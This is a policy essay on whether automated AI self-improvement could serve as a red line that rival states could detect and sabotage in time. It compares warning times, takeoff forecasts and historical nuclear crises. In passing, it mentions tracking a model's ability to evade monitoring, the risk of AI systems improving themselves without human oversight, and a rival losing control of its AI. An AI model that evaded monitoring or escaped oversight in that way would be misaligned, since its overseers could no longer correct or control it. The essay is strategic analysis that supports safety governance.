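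Companies can shorten some of these delays. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. Checks during training could reveal a dangerous ability weeks earlier than a test at the end. Rival governments would benefit only if the developer or a spy told them the results.

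### A score shows a level, not a speed

Even if rival governments got an accurate score for every model on the day its training ended, they would know how capable each model was but not how fast its owner was about to advance. Whether a modest lead becomes a decisive one depends on that speed.

A company might have 1,000 human researchers and a model that is exactly as good at research as they are. If it has spare chips for 100 copies of the model, it has the equivalent of 1,100 researchers. With a λ of 0.6, as in the earlier examples, its research goes about 6% faster. If it has chips for 100,000 copies, it has the equivalent of 101,000 researchers and its research goes about 16 times as fast, provided it does not run short of chips for experiments. A rival that trails by six months would face a gap of a little over six months of ordinary progress in the first case and about eight years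 in the second, even though the model's score is the same in both.

Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about economic power, which they expect to depend both on how capable a country's AI systems are and on how many chips it has to run them. A capability threshold measures only the first, so a small country with a copy of a leading model would count as equally dangerous as the superpower that built it.

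A model's capability score can even stay flat while the danger grows. A company that agrees not to train models above a certain level can still use its existing models to develop better algorithms. It could do this for a year without raising its best score, then make a sudden large advance when it resumed training. For this reason, Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks it "crucial to limit AI R&D rather than just training runs or model capabilities." He adds that if China stole the accumulated algorithms, the pause would probably end immediately.

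Governments could calculate the speed of progress from a series of scores. The second half of each company's threshold does something like this, but only after a delay. Under OpenAI's rule, progress must run at five times the 2024 pace for several months. If "several" means six, the company will have made two and a half years of progress at the old pace by the time it crosses the threshold. The critique of OpenAI's rule puts the figure at roughly three years and calls this too late. By then, the company's lead over a rival six months behind would have reached its full size.

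Anthropic's rule is stricter because it requires only a doubling in the speed of progress, and Anthropic may act when it *expects* one. If the doubling lasted six months, the leader would end up a year ahead of the same rival. But smaller changes are harder to measure. The critique cites an Epoch AI estimate of how quickly pretraining algorithms improve, which has a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so progress could double in speed and remain within that range. Anthropic must also judge whether automation plausibly caused the doubling, since extra staff or computing could produce one too.

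The best argument for watching an activity instead of a score is that once a rival has turned its research over to thousands of AI systems, a government has reason to expect faster progress before any series of scores could reveal it. But the start of a recursion doesn't show how fast progress will be. A university that let ten AI agents run a research project on one server, with no people involved, would meet the definition of a recursion without worrying anyone. Hendrycks avoids this problem in a post that MIRI quotes, where his example of a red line is "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". A state that applies this trigger has to know both how many chips a rival is using and what they are doing.

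Pachocki prefers a measure of general intelligence that applies "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process". This has an advantage for deterrence, because a developer might produce a dangerous model while people are still doing some of the research. A trigger set at full automation would miss that model, but a capability threshold might not. Kaplan would use both kinds of measure. To avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, he recommends tracking how much AI speeds up AI research, along with pretraining loss, overall ability after training and the ability to evade monitoring.

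### The ability comes before the activity

A recursion needs a model that can already do AI research, so a threshold set at that ability should give an earlier warning than the recursion itself, as long as testing is prompt. MIRI makes this objection, writing that a state that reacts to AI systems already deployed to improve themselves is reacting "as late in the game as one could possibly react." The distance from an acceptable use of AI, such as writing software unaided, to a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal may be very short.

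How much earlier the warning comes depends on how soon the developer puts its new model to work. That could be almost immediately, because the chips used for training can run copies of the model as soon as training ends. If testing then took 25 days, as it did to confirm Astra's abilities, the recursion could have been running for more than three weeks before anyone was sure the model could sustain it. In that case, a threshold at full research ability would give no extra warning.

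A lower capability threshold would give earlier warning. METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI can handle, has been doubling about every 131 days. If full automation requires a four-month horizon and the trend holds, AI would cross a one-month threshold two doublings earlier, or about 262 days. A 25-day delay for testing would still leave most of that time. The warning would be shorter if AI were already speeding up research, because the horizon would then grow faster.

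The critique of OpenAI's red line proposes such a threshold, a halt when a model's horizon reaches two months, as tested by an independent body. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that a leading conference will accept. The figure is somewhat arbitrary, as the critique acknowledges, but two governments could at least check whether a model had reached it. Anthropic also says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements.

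MIRI also sees problems with drawing the line earlier, at the development of research ability. Because progress in AI tends to be general, a company that sets out to build a model that programs better will probably also build one that is better at AI research, so this line would restrict much ordinary commercial work. Developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be even at a narrow skill such as finding flaws in software, and a foreign government has to follow their progress from a distance. MIRI would draw the line earlier still, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres.

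These objections are serious, but only some of them concern lateness. One that does is that prediction is difficult, so a company could pass a threshold unexpectedly. The generality of progress raises a different problem, because an early threshold will catch many projects that were never going to threaten anyone.

### Late warnings and false alarms

The claim that capability thresholds warn too late is right about thresholds for general capability. If a threat takes effect only when a model matches people at everything, a rival's AI systems can do first-rate research for months before any of them meets the threshold. Thresholds based on Good's ultraintelligent machine or the American commission's definition of AGI would both warn too late for this reason.

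The argument is mostly right about finished weapons as well. If a recursion produces the decisive weapon, a threshold set at the weapon itself will be crossed only after the event it was supposed to prevent. But dangerous abilities can also appear before anyone has fully automated AI research. Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattack in September 2026, while people still directed the company's research, although the ability to break into many well-protected systems is not a strategic monopoly.

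The claim that capability thresholds warn too late is wrong for thresholds based on a model's ability to automate AI research, except where testing is slow or the threshold is set too high. A state that relied on such a threshold might well be warned earlier than one that waited for recursion, so the case for acting on recursion instead has to rest on fewer false alarms.

Suppose that five countries obtain models able to automate AI research, and one of them uses its model to start a recursion. A trigger based on capability would expose all five to the threat of attack, even though four had only trained or bought a model. If a company published such a model's weights, every country with enough chips to run it would cross the capability threshold within days. A trigger based on recursion would apply only to the country that started one, so the other four could keep their models without fear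 of attack.

Anthropic uses both kinds of test, under the heading "Capability or usage threshold", for a milder purpose than deterrence. Its regular risk reports must cover any internal model it is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". A company can easily observe how its own staff use its models. A foreign government can't, and its rivals will have every reason to hide what their chips are doing or to keep a few people nominally in charge. A trigger based on usage may therefore miss more real cases than one based on capability, even if it raises fewer false alarms.

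If a state responds to a capability threshold by asking questions or demanding inspections, a false alarm does little harm, and the extra months of warning are worth having. If it responds with sabotage, a false alarm could start a war over a project that posed no threat. The stronger the response, the more sense it makes to wait until automated AI research begins. But waiting uses up most of the warning that the capability threshold would have given, so a state should wait only if it can still stop a recursion that has already begun.

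## Whether states could react before the loop finishes

To stop a recursion that has already begun, a state has to notice that a rival's project has changed, work out what the change means, decide what to do, prepare an operation and carry it out, all while the recursion continues.

### The warning-time calculation

Warning time is the part of the recursion that remains once the state has acted:

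warning time = length of the recursion − (detection + assessment + decision + action)

Suppose, for illustration, that a state needs eight months to respond: three to detect the recursion, two to assess it, one to decide, and two to act, which includes both preparing the sabotage and carrying it out. The state would finish with four months to spare if the recursion takes 12 months to reach superintelligence, but two months too late if it takes six.

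Nobody knows in advance how long a recursion will last, and the average warning time can mislead. If the recursion is equally likely to last 6, 12 or 24 months, a state could have six months of warning on average and still be too late one time in three.

A four-month margin also provides limited safety. At ten times the ordinary pace, the speed that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use as an illustration, the project makes almost seven years' worth of progress in those first eight months. Destroying its chips would not destroy its discoveries if someone had kept copies elsewhere. Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks could prevent the attack. A much weaker system might also be able to prevent it if it was good enough at defending data centres, so the deadline for attacking may come before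 superintelligence.

Detection and assessment are probably the hardest steps to shorten. Research could speed up inside a company before its products change the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes this as an explosion that "outpaces external observation". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that if a dangerous activity needs only a little extra training of an existing model, other countries may get almost no early warning.

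Even perfect information about a project's progress might not help much. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models research as a series of separate ideas that arrive at random, but more often as the software improves. It calculates how many ideas an observer must see to tell an accelerating loop from steady growth, assuming that the observer knows the normal rate and exactly when each idea arrived. Its approximate formula gives about 29 ideas if each one improves the software by 10%, with an error rate of 5% and the returns to research that Chan and colleagues use. By then, about two thirds of the average time to the model's explosion has passed. If each idea improves the software by only 1%, the observer needs about 130 ideas, but these arrive after about two fifths of that time. An intelligence service would see few of these ideas and would not know the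 normal rate.

A government also should not expect to learn, partway through the loop, exactly how long it has left. Li and colleagues show that in their model the uncertainty about the remaining time shrinks only in proportion to that time. If each idea doubled the software's efficiency and four months remained on average, the standard deviation would be about six weeks, however long the state had been watching. They stress that their figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

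### How long a recursion might last

Hendrycks and Khoja write that the recursion would take "months to years" in most projections, but that range is too wide to show that rivals would have time to act. An eight-month response would be possible if the recursion took three years, but not if it took three months.

They contrast this range with the days to weeks they attribute to David Abecassis, but the main text of his essay, MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, gives no figure. It says that some people find it plausible that a recursion could go "too quickly for the recursion to be identified and responded to". A six-month recursion would be too quick for a state that needed eight months to identify it and respond, so showing that recursions take months does not answer the objection.

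*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which accompanied the widely read superintelligence scenario *AI 2027*, is one of the most detailed forecasts. It divides the path to superintelligence into stages and estimates how long each would take human researchers without AI help or extra chips, then how much faster AI would make the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess, for example, that people would need 19 years to get from an AI that matches the best human researcher to one that is vastly better. This would take nine months at 25 times human speed and less than one month at 250 times. They expect the speed to rise from 25 to 250 times along the way, and their median dates for the two systems are four months apart.

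They expected superintelligence about a year after an AI that could do all the coding. Their median dates put it about nine months after AI could do all the research, which is the earliest that a recursion could begin. On that forecast, the hypothetical eight-month response would leave one month to spare. But the forecast is very uncertain. If the coding system arrived in March 2027, their 80% interval for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100, and they acknowledge that they relied substantially on intuition.

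In December 2025 the same group published a new forecasting model, described in *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025). It gives more weight to research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results, and it allows for growth in chip supply. In its median case, improvements in taste alone do not make progress accelerate. Its typical path to superintelligence is slower than the old model's, though it still gave a 38% chance of one as fast as the old median. The forecasters have since added the time it takes to retrain an AI model, which makes the fastest outcomes less likely.

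Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a median of two years for this path in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Lifland also described slower takeoffs as less pressing because people could respond to them later.

In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden estimate how much progress automation would bring, without setting superintelligence as the endpoint. They choose ranges for the initial speed-up, the returns to research and the distance to the limits of software, then run many simulations.

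| Forecast | The clock starts when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | AI can do all the coding | Superintelligence in about 1 year (median) |
| Lifland, in AI Futures Project, December 2025 | AI can do all the coding | Superintelligence within 1 year: 30%; within 3 years: 60% |
| Lifland, on AXRP, 2026 | AI can do all the coding | Median 2 years; 20% chance of about 10 years or more |
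| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | AI can do all the research | More than 3 years' progress in under 1 year: about 60%; more than 10 years' progress: about 20% |

The first three rows overstate the length of a recursion, because they start when AI first does all the coding, and people may still be choosing the experiments then. If Lifland gives a 30% chance that the whole path takes less than a year, the chance that the recursion alone does must be at least 30%. Subtracting one median date from another, as in the nine-month figure above, is a risky way to estimate the time between them. Lifland's median dates for automated coding and for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything are three years apart, but the median estimate of the time between them is only about 1.25 years, because the distributions for both dates have long tails.

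These forecasts are not independent evidence, because three come from overlapping teams and all depend on guesses about how good AI will become at research nobody has yet seen it do. Still, in all of them, a recursion lasting less than a year and one lasting several years are both serious possibilities.

### How fast states have reacted before

Although governments have never had to respond to an automated AI research loop, they have responded to rivals' nuclear programmes, taking anywhere from days to years.

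| Case | Firm sign | Response | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in Cuba | Aerial photographs, 14 October 1962 | Blockade in force, 24 October 1962 | 10 days |
| Soviet atomic test | Radioactive air sample, 3 September 1949 | President Truman's announcement, 23 September 1949 | 20 days |
| Syrian reactor | Photographs from inside, March 2007 | Israeli air strike, 6 September 2007 | 6 months |
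| Chinese bomb | Intelligence estimate, December 1960 | Decision not to attack, September 1964 | Nearly 4 years |
| Stuxnet | Exposure of Iran's Natanz plant, August 2002 | Damage to centrifuges, 2009–10 | About 7 years |

Five days after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, an American aircraft collected fallout from it over the North Pacific. Scientists took less than three weeks to confirm the source, even though American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. They could do this quickly because the United States already sampled the air regularly and because only a nuclear explosion leaves that mixture of radioactive material. A state can also set up surveillance of data centres in advance, but automated research has no equally distinctive trace. The American response was also easier to carry out than sabotage, since Truman only announced the test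 and, four months later, ordered work on a hydrogen bomb.

The United States had years of warning about China's bomb. Its analysts expected a test in about 1963, and that summer an American envoy asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev about acting together against the Chinese programme, without success. In August 1964 analysts could see that a test site was nearly ready, but they doubted that China had enough material for a bomb. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September, and China tested its bomb a month later. A longer recursion would therefore not guarantee a response. Leaders may use the extra time to decide that they can accept the result, and analysts who can see the buildings may still be wrong about something essential that is hidden from them.

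The Cuban missile crisis is the most encouraging case for a fast response. President Kennedy had clear photographs of the missiles, and he had ships, aircraft and contingency plans ready. But the ten days don't include the time it took to discover the missiles. Soviet ships had begun delivering them more than a month earlier, and American intelligence had dismissed the possibility. Having time to decide also changed Kennedy's decision. Most of his advisers leaned towards an air strike on the first day, but after nearly a week of argument he chose a blockade, which let Khrushchev back down. In a faster recursion, leaders might have to choose on the first day.

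Israel's strike on the Syrian reactor is closer to the kind of attack threatened under MAIM, since Israel attacked a project before it could produce a weapon. Even so, Israel took six months to strike after obtaining photographs from inside the building. It first asked the United States to bomb the reactor, and President Bush declined. The target was a single building, which Syria did not rebuild. Israel also had a fairly clear deadline, because bombing a working reactor would have spread radioactive material. An AI project could run in several places, and attackers might not know when it would pass the point of no return.

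Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, shows how long a new form of sabotage can take to prepare. The United States and Israel reportedly began the operation around 2006, about three years before the worst of the damage. MIRI notes that the worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A state that began designing such an attack after detecting a recursion would have little chance of finishing in time.

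The dispute over Iran's nuclear program also produced a measure much like warning time. "Breakout time" is how long Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials put it at two to three months before the 2015 nuclear agreement, which limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium stocks so that breakout would take at least a year and other governments would have time to notice and respond. After the agreement broke down, officials estimated breakout at about 12 days in 2023, yet Israel and the United States did not bomb the main enrichment sites until June 2025. They could wait partly because inspectors were still reporting on the uranium, and because Iran would have needed more time to turn it into a weapon. With a recursion, states might have neither inspectors' reports nor a similar final step that gives them more time to react.

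These cases suggest that eight months is not an especially pessimistic estimate for the whole response. States acted within days only when they could already detect the threat and had the forces to meet it. They also understood what a nuclear weapon could do. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments would recognise a decisive advance in AI with similar confidence, and without that confidence, assessing the threat could take longer than any other step.

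### The range of speeds in which a response would work

A threat to respond is useful only against a recursion that is fast enough to be dangerous and slow enough to stop, and that range could be narrow. Suppose, in another invented example, that superintelligence is ten years of ordinary progress away when the leader starts its recursion, that a gap of five years of ordinary progress is enough to dominate a rival, and that the faster pace stays constant. With a six-month calendar lead, the leader reaches that gap only if research runs at least ten times as fast as before. At 15 times the ordinary pace, the recursion ends after eight months, just as the rival finishes its response. In this example, the threat can work only between those speeds, when the recursion lasts between 8 and 12 months.

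| Calendar lead | Slowest pace that is dangerous | Pace that outruns an 8-month response | Pace that outruns a 3-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20 times | 15 times | 40 times |
| 6 months | 10 times | 15 times | 40 times |
| 12 months | 5 times | 15 times | 40 times |

With a three-month lead and an eight-month response, any recursion fast enough to be dangerous is too fast to stop. Cutting the response to three months restores a range of speeds, from 20 to 40 times the ordinary pace, at which recursion is dangerous but can still be stopped. These figures depend on assumptions nobody can check, especially the size of a decisive gap. Whatever the exact figures, recursion has to run faster to be dangerous in a close race, so the closer the United States and China are, the faster each must be able to respond.

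If the recursion is slow, a state loses little by being unable to threaten its rival, since the rival cannot get far enough ahead to dominate it. The state might still want to stop a slow recursion for fear that the rival would lose control of its AI. A fast recursion is the bigger problem, because it is the most dangerous and the state could not carry out its threat in time. Lifland's figures give at least a 30% chance that the recursion takes less than a year. If the response takes eight months, it would come too late in an appreciable share of those cases.

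### Ways to gain time

A state can prepare before there is anything to respond to. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it as part of their job, and need little justification to do so. The contrast between Cuba and Stuxnet supports this point. If a finished plan cut the last step of the hypothetical response from two months to two weeks, the total would fall from eight months to six and a half. That is still longer than a six-month recursion, so the state would also have to save time on detection or assessment.

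Preparations may also go out of date. For example, a planned cyberattack may depend on flaws that the rival repairs, perhaps with the help of its improving AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that governments are slow and may not develop the necessary methods of sabotage soon enough. Hendrycks and Khoja mention that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years, but this would be slow to affect a recursion running on chips its owner already had.

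States could also gain time by using one of the earlier red lines that Hendrycks and Khoja allow for. In the invented example, a tripwire six months before the start of a six-month recursion would turn a two-month shortfall into four months of warning. But an earlier tripwire would also bring back the false alarms that waiting for a recursion avoids. The limits in the Iran agreement gained time in a related way, by making the activity itself take longer. A limit on the number of chips a project could use for automated research might likewise slow a recursion enough for other states to respond, if they could verify the limit.

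The most ambitious reply is that deterrence can work even if the response would often fail. A government will hesitate to start a recursion that it expects sabotage to ruin, and it does not know how long the recursion will take either. Suppose again that 6, 12 and 24 months are equally likely. An eight-month response would then be fast enough in two cases out of three, and if sabotage works in two-thirds of those cases, it stops the recursion 44% of the time. A cautious government might be unwilling to risk its most valuable technology at those odds. MIRI agrees that a high enough chance of failure could deter risk-averse leaders, but doubts that it would deter a state that saw superintelligence as its only route to lasting security.

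Sabotage may also delay a project rather than stop it. *Refining MAIM* reports that in tabletop exercises the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. Repeated attacks could still gain a lot of time. If each attack set a project back by two months and the attacker could repeat it every three, the last four months of work would take a year. But the rival would have strong reason to learn from each attack and make the next one harder.

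The threat of sabotage could even make a recursion faster. A government that expects sabotage after about eight months has reason to save up chips and improvements, hide the start, and then run everything at full scale to finish sooner. The deterring state would then have to prepare for a shorter recursion than it originally feared.

### A hair-trigger balance

These replies all ask governments to act sooner or be readier to act. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) described the danger of this in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, six months before Hendrycks and Khoja published their defence. In a passage Mazarr later quoted, they argue that nobody will know when a rival's AI has reached the critical point, so each side will watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and the outcome could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

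The easiest way for a state to respond faster is to assess the evidence less carefully. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it sees ten suspicious developments a year, all of them harmless. If it spends two months on each and wrongly identifies a recursion 1% of the time, it has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm that year. If it spends two weeks on each and is wrong 5% of the time, the chance rises to about 40%. A frightened government might accept the higher risk because the six weeks saved could let it stop a real recursion in time. Its rival, knowing this, might protect its project or prepare to strike first.

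Governments might also let AI systems make part of the decision. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would give states less time to decide in a crisis and encourage them to automate their decisions. They cite the political scientist Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI programmed to assume that its opponents were rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. They add that even unfounded worries about a first strike "might make states quick on the trigger in a crisis".

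Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence. They argue that states unable to see each other's progress would be tempted to strike early whether or not anyone had named the doctrine. They expect agreed escalation ladders, inspections and regular talks to reduce the temptation. This is persuasive if the inspections exist, and Chan and colleagues also urge governments to gain more visibility into automated research. But inspections reduce the danger by making detection and assessment faster without making them less careful, and states would need them before the first crisis. If states publicly promised to sabotage recursions before inspections were in place, they would rely more heavily on the same unreliable evidence.

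An escalation ladder can also help a government act sooner, because demanding an explanation or slowing down one training run requires less certainty than bombing a data centre. The government can take the first step early and keep collecting evidence. But the rival may not recognise that step as limited, especially if it is a secret cyberattack that nobody explains.

Mazarr would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while both invest in intelligence, keep up with the frontier and make their societies harder to harm. He proposes this because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, none of which would let one state dominate. If he is right, progress will be at the slow end of the range and states will have little need to respond quickly. The forecasts above do not justify that much confidence, but resilience is also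 useful if progress is faster. During the Cold War, nuclear forces that could survive a first strike gave leaders less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Frelinger and Mueller use similar reasoning in their strategy of riding out the arrival of AGI.

A state has to build that resilience well before a recursion starts. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the American Columbia-class submarine, which is meant to carry nuclear missiles for most of the century. Construction of the first one formally began in 2020, and the navy is due to receive it in 2031.

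## How recursion compares with other possible triggers

A state that doubts it could stop a recursion in time may prefer a different trigger for its threat. It could respond to a rival's general progress in AI, a model that can do AI research, a large build-up of chips or a finished weapon. It could also choose not to rely on any single trigger. The case for recursion depends on its doing better than these alternatives.

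The possible triggers differ mainly in whether a state must cross the line to gain a decisive advantage, how early the line comes, how much harmless activity it would cover, and how clearly crossing it signals intent.

| Trigger | Must a state cross it? | How early? | Harmless activity caught | Signal of intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion | No, though it may be the fastest route | Late, but before most of the gains | Little, if it covers only large projects | Moderate |
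| General capability (matching people at everything) | No | Possibly after a recursion has begun | A great deal | Almost none |
| Research-automation capability | Only on routes through automated research | Just before a recursion, or months before if set lower | Every country that has such a model | Weak |
| Concentration of chips | On nearly every route, but less so as algorithms improve | Years before | Most commercial AI | Almost none |
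| Finished weapon | Yes, if the weapon itself gives the advantage | Usually too late | Little for a missile defence, a lot for cyber tools | Strong for a missile defence, weak for cyber tools |
| No single trigger | Does not apply | As each danger appears | Depends on the response | Builds up from several signs |

Outsiders can also see a large data centre far more easily than they can tell what a model can do or whether people still direct the research.

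The advantage of recursion as a trigger is that it would expose few harmless projects to attack and still come early enough to be of some use, although it does not rank first on necessity or earliness. A government would therefore choose recursion if it mostly fears an unnecessary war, and chips if it mostly fears missing a threat.

### Whether a decisive advantage requires a recursion

The first of the seven conditions MIRI lists for successful deterrence is that a state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line. Otherwise, a rival could win without crossing it.

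The simplest way to get ahead without recursion is to train larger models. If the effective scale of the best models again grows ninefold in an ordinary year, a country that used ten times its rival's computing power in a training run would be about one year of ordinary progress ahead. A five-year lead would require about 59,000 times as much. Larger training runs alone therefore look like a poor route to dominance, unless a decisive ability appears suddenly at a scale that only one country can reach.

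New ideas are harder to rule out. Human researchers invented the transformer, and Mazarr thinks true superintelligence will probably need training approaches that go beyond the language models built on it. If one country's scientists found such an approach and kept it secret, they might gain a lead of years without automating AI research. *Against racing to AGI* makes a related objection to MAIM, that some advances do not depend on big computer clusters in particular places, so it is hard to see how MAIM would stop them.

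There is more evidence about AI-assisted research. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic had commissioned METR's report and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. The report appeared two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

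Doubling the pace of research would turn a six-month lead into only one year of ordinary progress. But the pace could keep rising while people remain involved, and research could go ten times faster with people still doing 9% of the work.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that a single threshold separates safe from dangerous progress. It models AI development with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. A small gain in ability amplifies itself only when the number is above 1. In one scenario the number stays below 1 throughout, but AI reaches human-level ability and superintelligence sooner than it would without feedback from self-improvement. In another, the number rises slightly above 1 and falls back well before AI reaches human level, with no obvious take-off. The scenarios are illustrations, but they suggest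 that a rival could pull ahead without a self-sustaining loop, and that such a loop could have little effect if it did start.

A state could also build AI for one military task. For example, a system could find mobile missile launchers in satellite images without being able to design a language model. Hendrycks and colleagues list such a system as a possible superweapon. But the rival could still retaliate with its submarines, so specialised AI seems more likely to provide a serious military edge than a decisive advantage.

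### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Governments have already treated an AI model as strategically important before any recursion. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from release because it could find flaws in software. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, writes that the model could find more than ten thousand flaws in networks that people had believed were highly secure.

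According to Goldstein, the press had reported by June that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working with the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, on offensive cyber operations. The Commerce Department had also ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Amodei wrote that Mythos Preview proved AI models were now "tools of global and national strategic consequence".

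Goldstein calls the model the most powerful cyberweapon in history, which is hard to check. But American officials evidently cared about what such models could do, whether people or AI had designed them. People still directed Anthropic's research, so a rival that watched only for recursion would have had no reason to react.

Mythos Preview did not give the United States a decisive advantage. China kept its nuclear weapons and its ability to develop AI. The episode therefore counts against using recursion as the only warning sign, but leaves open whether a state could dominate its rivals without recursion.

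Cyber ability would make an awkward trigger because a model that finds a flaw for an attacker can find the same flaw for someone who wants to repair it. A state that threatened to disable every such model would be threatening a large part of its rival's defences, and would probably want to keep similar models for itself.

### Abilities, chips and finished weapons

General capability does badly as a trigger on all four questions. A state could dominate its rivals with AI that excelled only at research, without ever crossing a general capability threshold. Companies are trying to cross that threshold for commercial reasons, so their success would reveal little about their government's plans.

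Hendrycks and colleagues raise a further objection to capability thresholds when they discuss a voluntary moratorium, under which countries would stop development once tests found a hazardous ability such as hacking. They argue that militaries want exactly those abilities and would carry on. This is a fair criticism of voluntary promises, but it applies at least as strongly to recursion, which they call "a powerful lure" for states that want to overtake their rivals. Their own proposal differs because it includes a threat of force, which a state could attach to either trigger.

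A threshold for research-automation capability is a stronger alternative. It would cover every case of recursion, plus some projects that relied heavily on a model capable of automating research but kept people involved, so it does at least as well as recursion on necessity. If models are tested promptly, it would also trigger earlier than recursion, but with more false alarms.

MIRI would set the trigger much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Nearly every route to powerful AI needs large numbers of chips. Building the factories and data centres takes years, so states would have time to talk, inspect and argue before anyone had to consider an attack.

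The same chips can serve customers one day and run automated AI researchers the next. Ten of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed raised the trade-off between these uses. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries, so a company that could automate its research would have a strong reason to switch its chips to that work. A large data centre shows only that a country could run a recursion, and most of the commercial AI industry would be suspect by that standard.

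MIRI accepts this drawback because it wants to forestall advanced AI altogether, and it acknowledges that some of the benefits would arrive later. Catching a commercial data centre would nearly always be a false alarm for a government that wants to keep developing AI, but not for one that shares MIRI's aim. The threat would also leave a rival few acceptable ways to comply, which is the objection Rehman and colleagues raised against MAIM in general.

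A fixed limit on chips would weaken with time, too. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a project just below the limit can do 27 times as much after three years with the same hardware. To keep the limit meaningful, states would have to lower it repeatedly and demand that rivals switch off data centres they had built legally.

A trigger based on finished weapons usually gives warning too late. But a state that tests a missile defence able to stop its rival's whole arsenal has shown fairly clearly what it can do, and few harmless projects could be mistaken for such a test.

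### What starting a recursion would reveal

Handing research over to a large fleet of AI systems is more deliberate than training a capable model or filling a building with chips, but it still might not indicate a wish to dominate. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, so a company that started one might just be following its business plan.

A government might also start one out of fear. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, uses game theory to analyse how one party should choose whether to begin when another is making the same choice. An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a government has no wish to dominate anyone. It thinks each recursion has a 10% chance of ending in a disaster that would cost everyone 100 points, and that falling behind a rival's successful recursion would cost it 50. Its expected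 costs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival starts |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 0 | 55 |
| Government starts | 10 | 19 |

If the rival starts alone, the government faces an expected loss of 10 from disaster and 45 from falling behind. If both start, the chance of at least one disaster is 19%, but neither falls behind. The government does best to hold back if it is sure its rival will too, but to start if it thinks the rival is more than about 22% likely to start.

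From outside, this frightened government would look much like an aggressive one. The example also supports deterrence, because a threat could lower the probability that the rival starts to below 22% and so remove the government's own reason to start. Both sides would have to see the threat as reliable at the same time.

Hendrycks and Khoja judge a rival's intent partly by how it responds to pressure. If it hardens its project against attack and ignores demands for transparency, even after others have taken milder steps, they would treat that as ample confirmation of "belligerent intentions". But Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that no rival expects a first strike to succeed, and considers this stabilising. If the United States followed Mazarr's advice, it could therefore look belligerent to a Chinese government that used Hendrycks and Khoja's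 criteria.

### Many steps instead of one line

Mazarr doubts there will be any one moment worth guarding. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to arrive in some fields long before others. Biology and strategic decision-making, for example, may be too complex for more intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Even where AI helps greatly, people may need years to validate its discoveries or manufacture what it designs. Mazarr also expects developers to use a wider variety of training methods and computing systems, which would make progress even more uneven.

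On this view, the dangers would also arrive separately. Mazarr's examples include someone using AI to invent a lethal pathogen, an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure, and a model that causes harm on its own. Great powers might carry out few of the deliberate attacks, and threatening China's data centres would do little about the rest. Governments would manage each danger as it came. For instance, they could repair software in response to better hacking, or build decoys in response to better tracking of missile launchers, without first deciding whether either advance was the beginning of superintelligence.

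The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, supports part of this view in *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). It expects self-improvement to happen through many compounding improvements to models, their tools and the systems that connect them, and thinks a single breakthrough is unlikely.

But small steps can add up to a large advantage, and a rival may still overtake a state that adapts to each one. The steps can also come very close together. In the fastest scenario in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, AI passes human-level ability and superintelligence in a single burst of growth. Mazarr concedes that a single profound threshold, if one appeared, could force a government to confront strategic defeat. He also says that leaders might act dangerously if they merely believed such a threshold was near.

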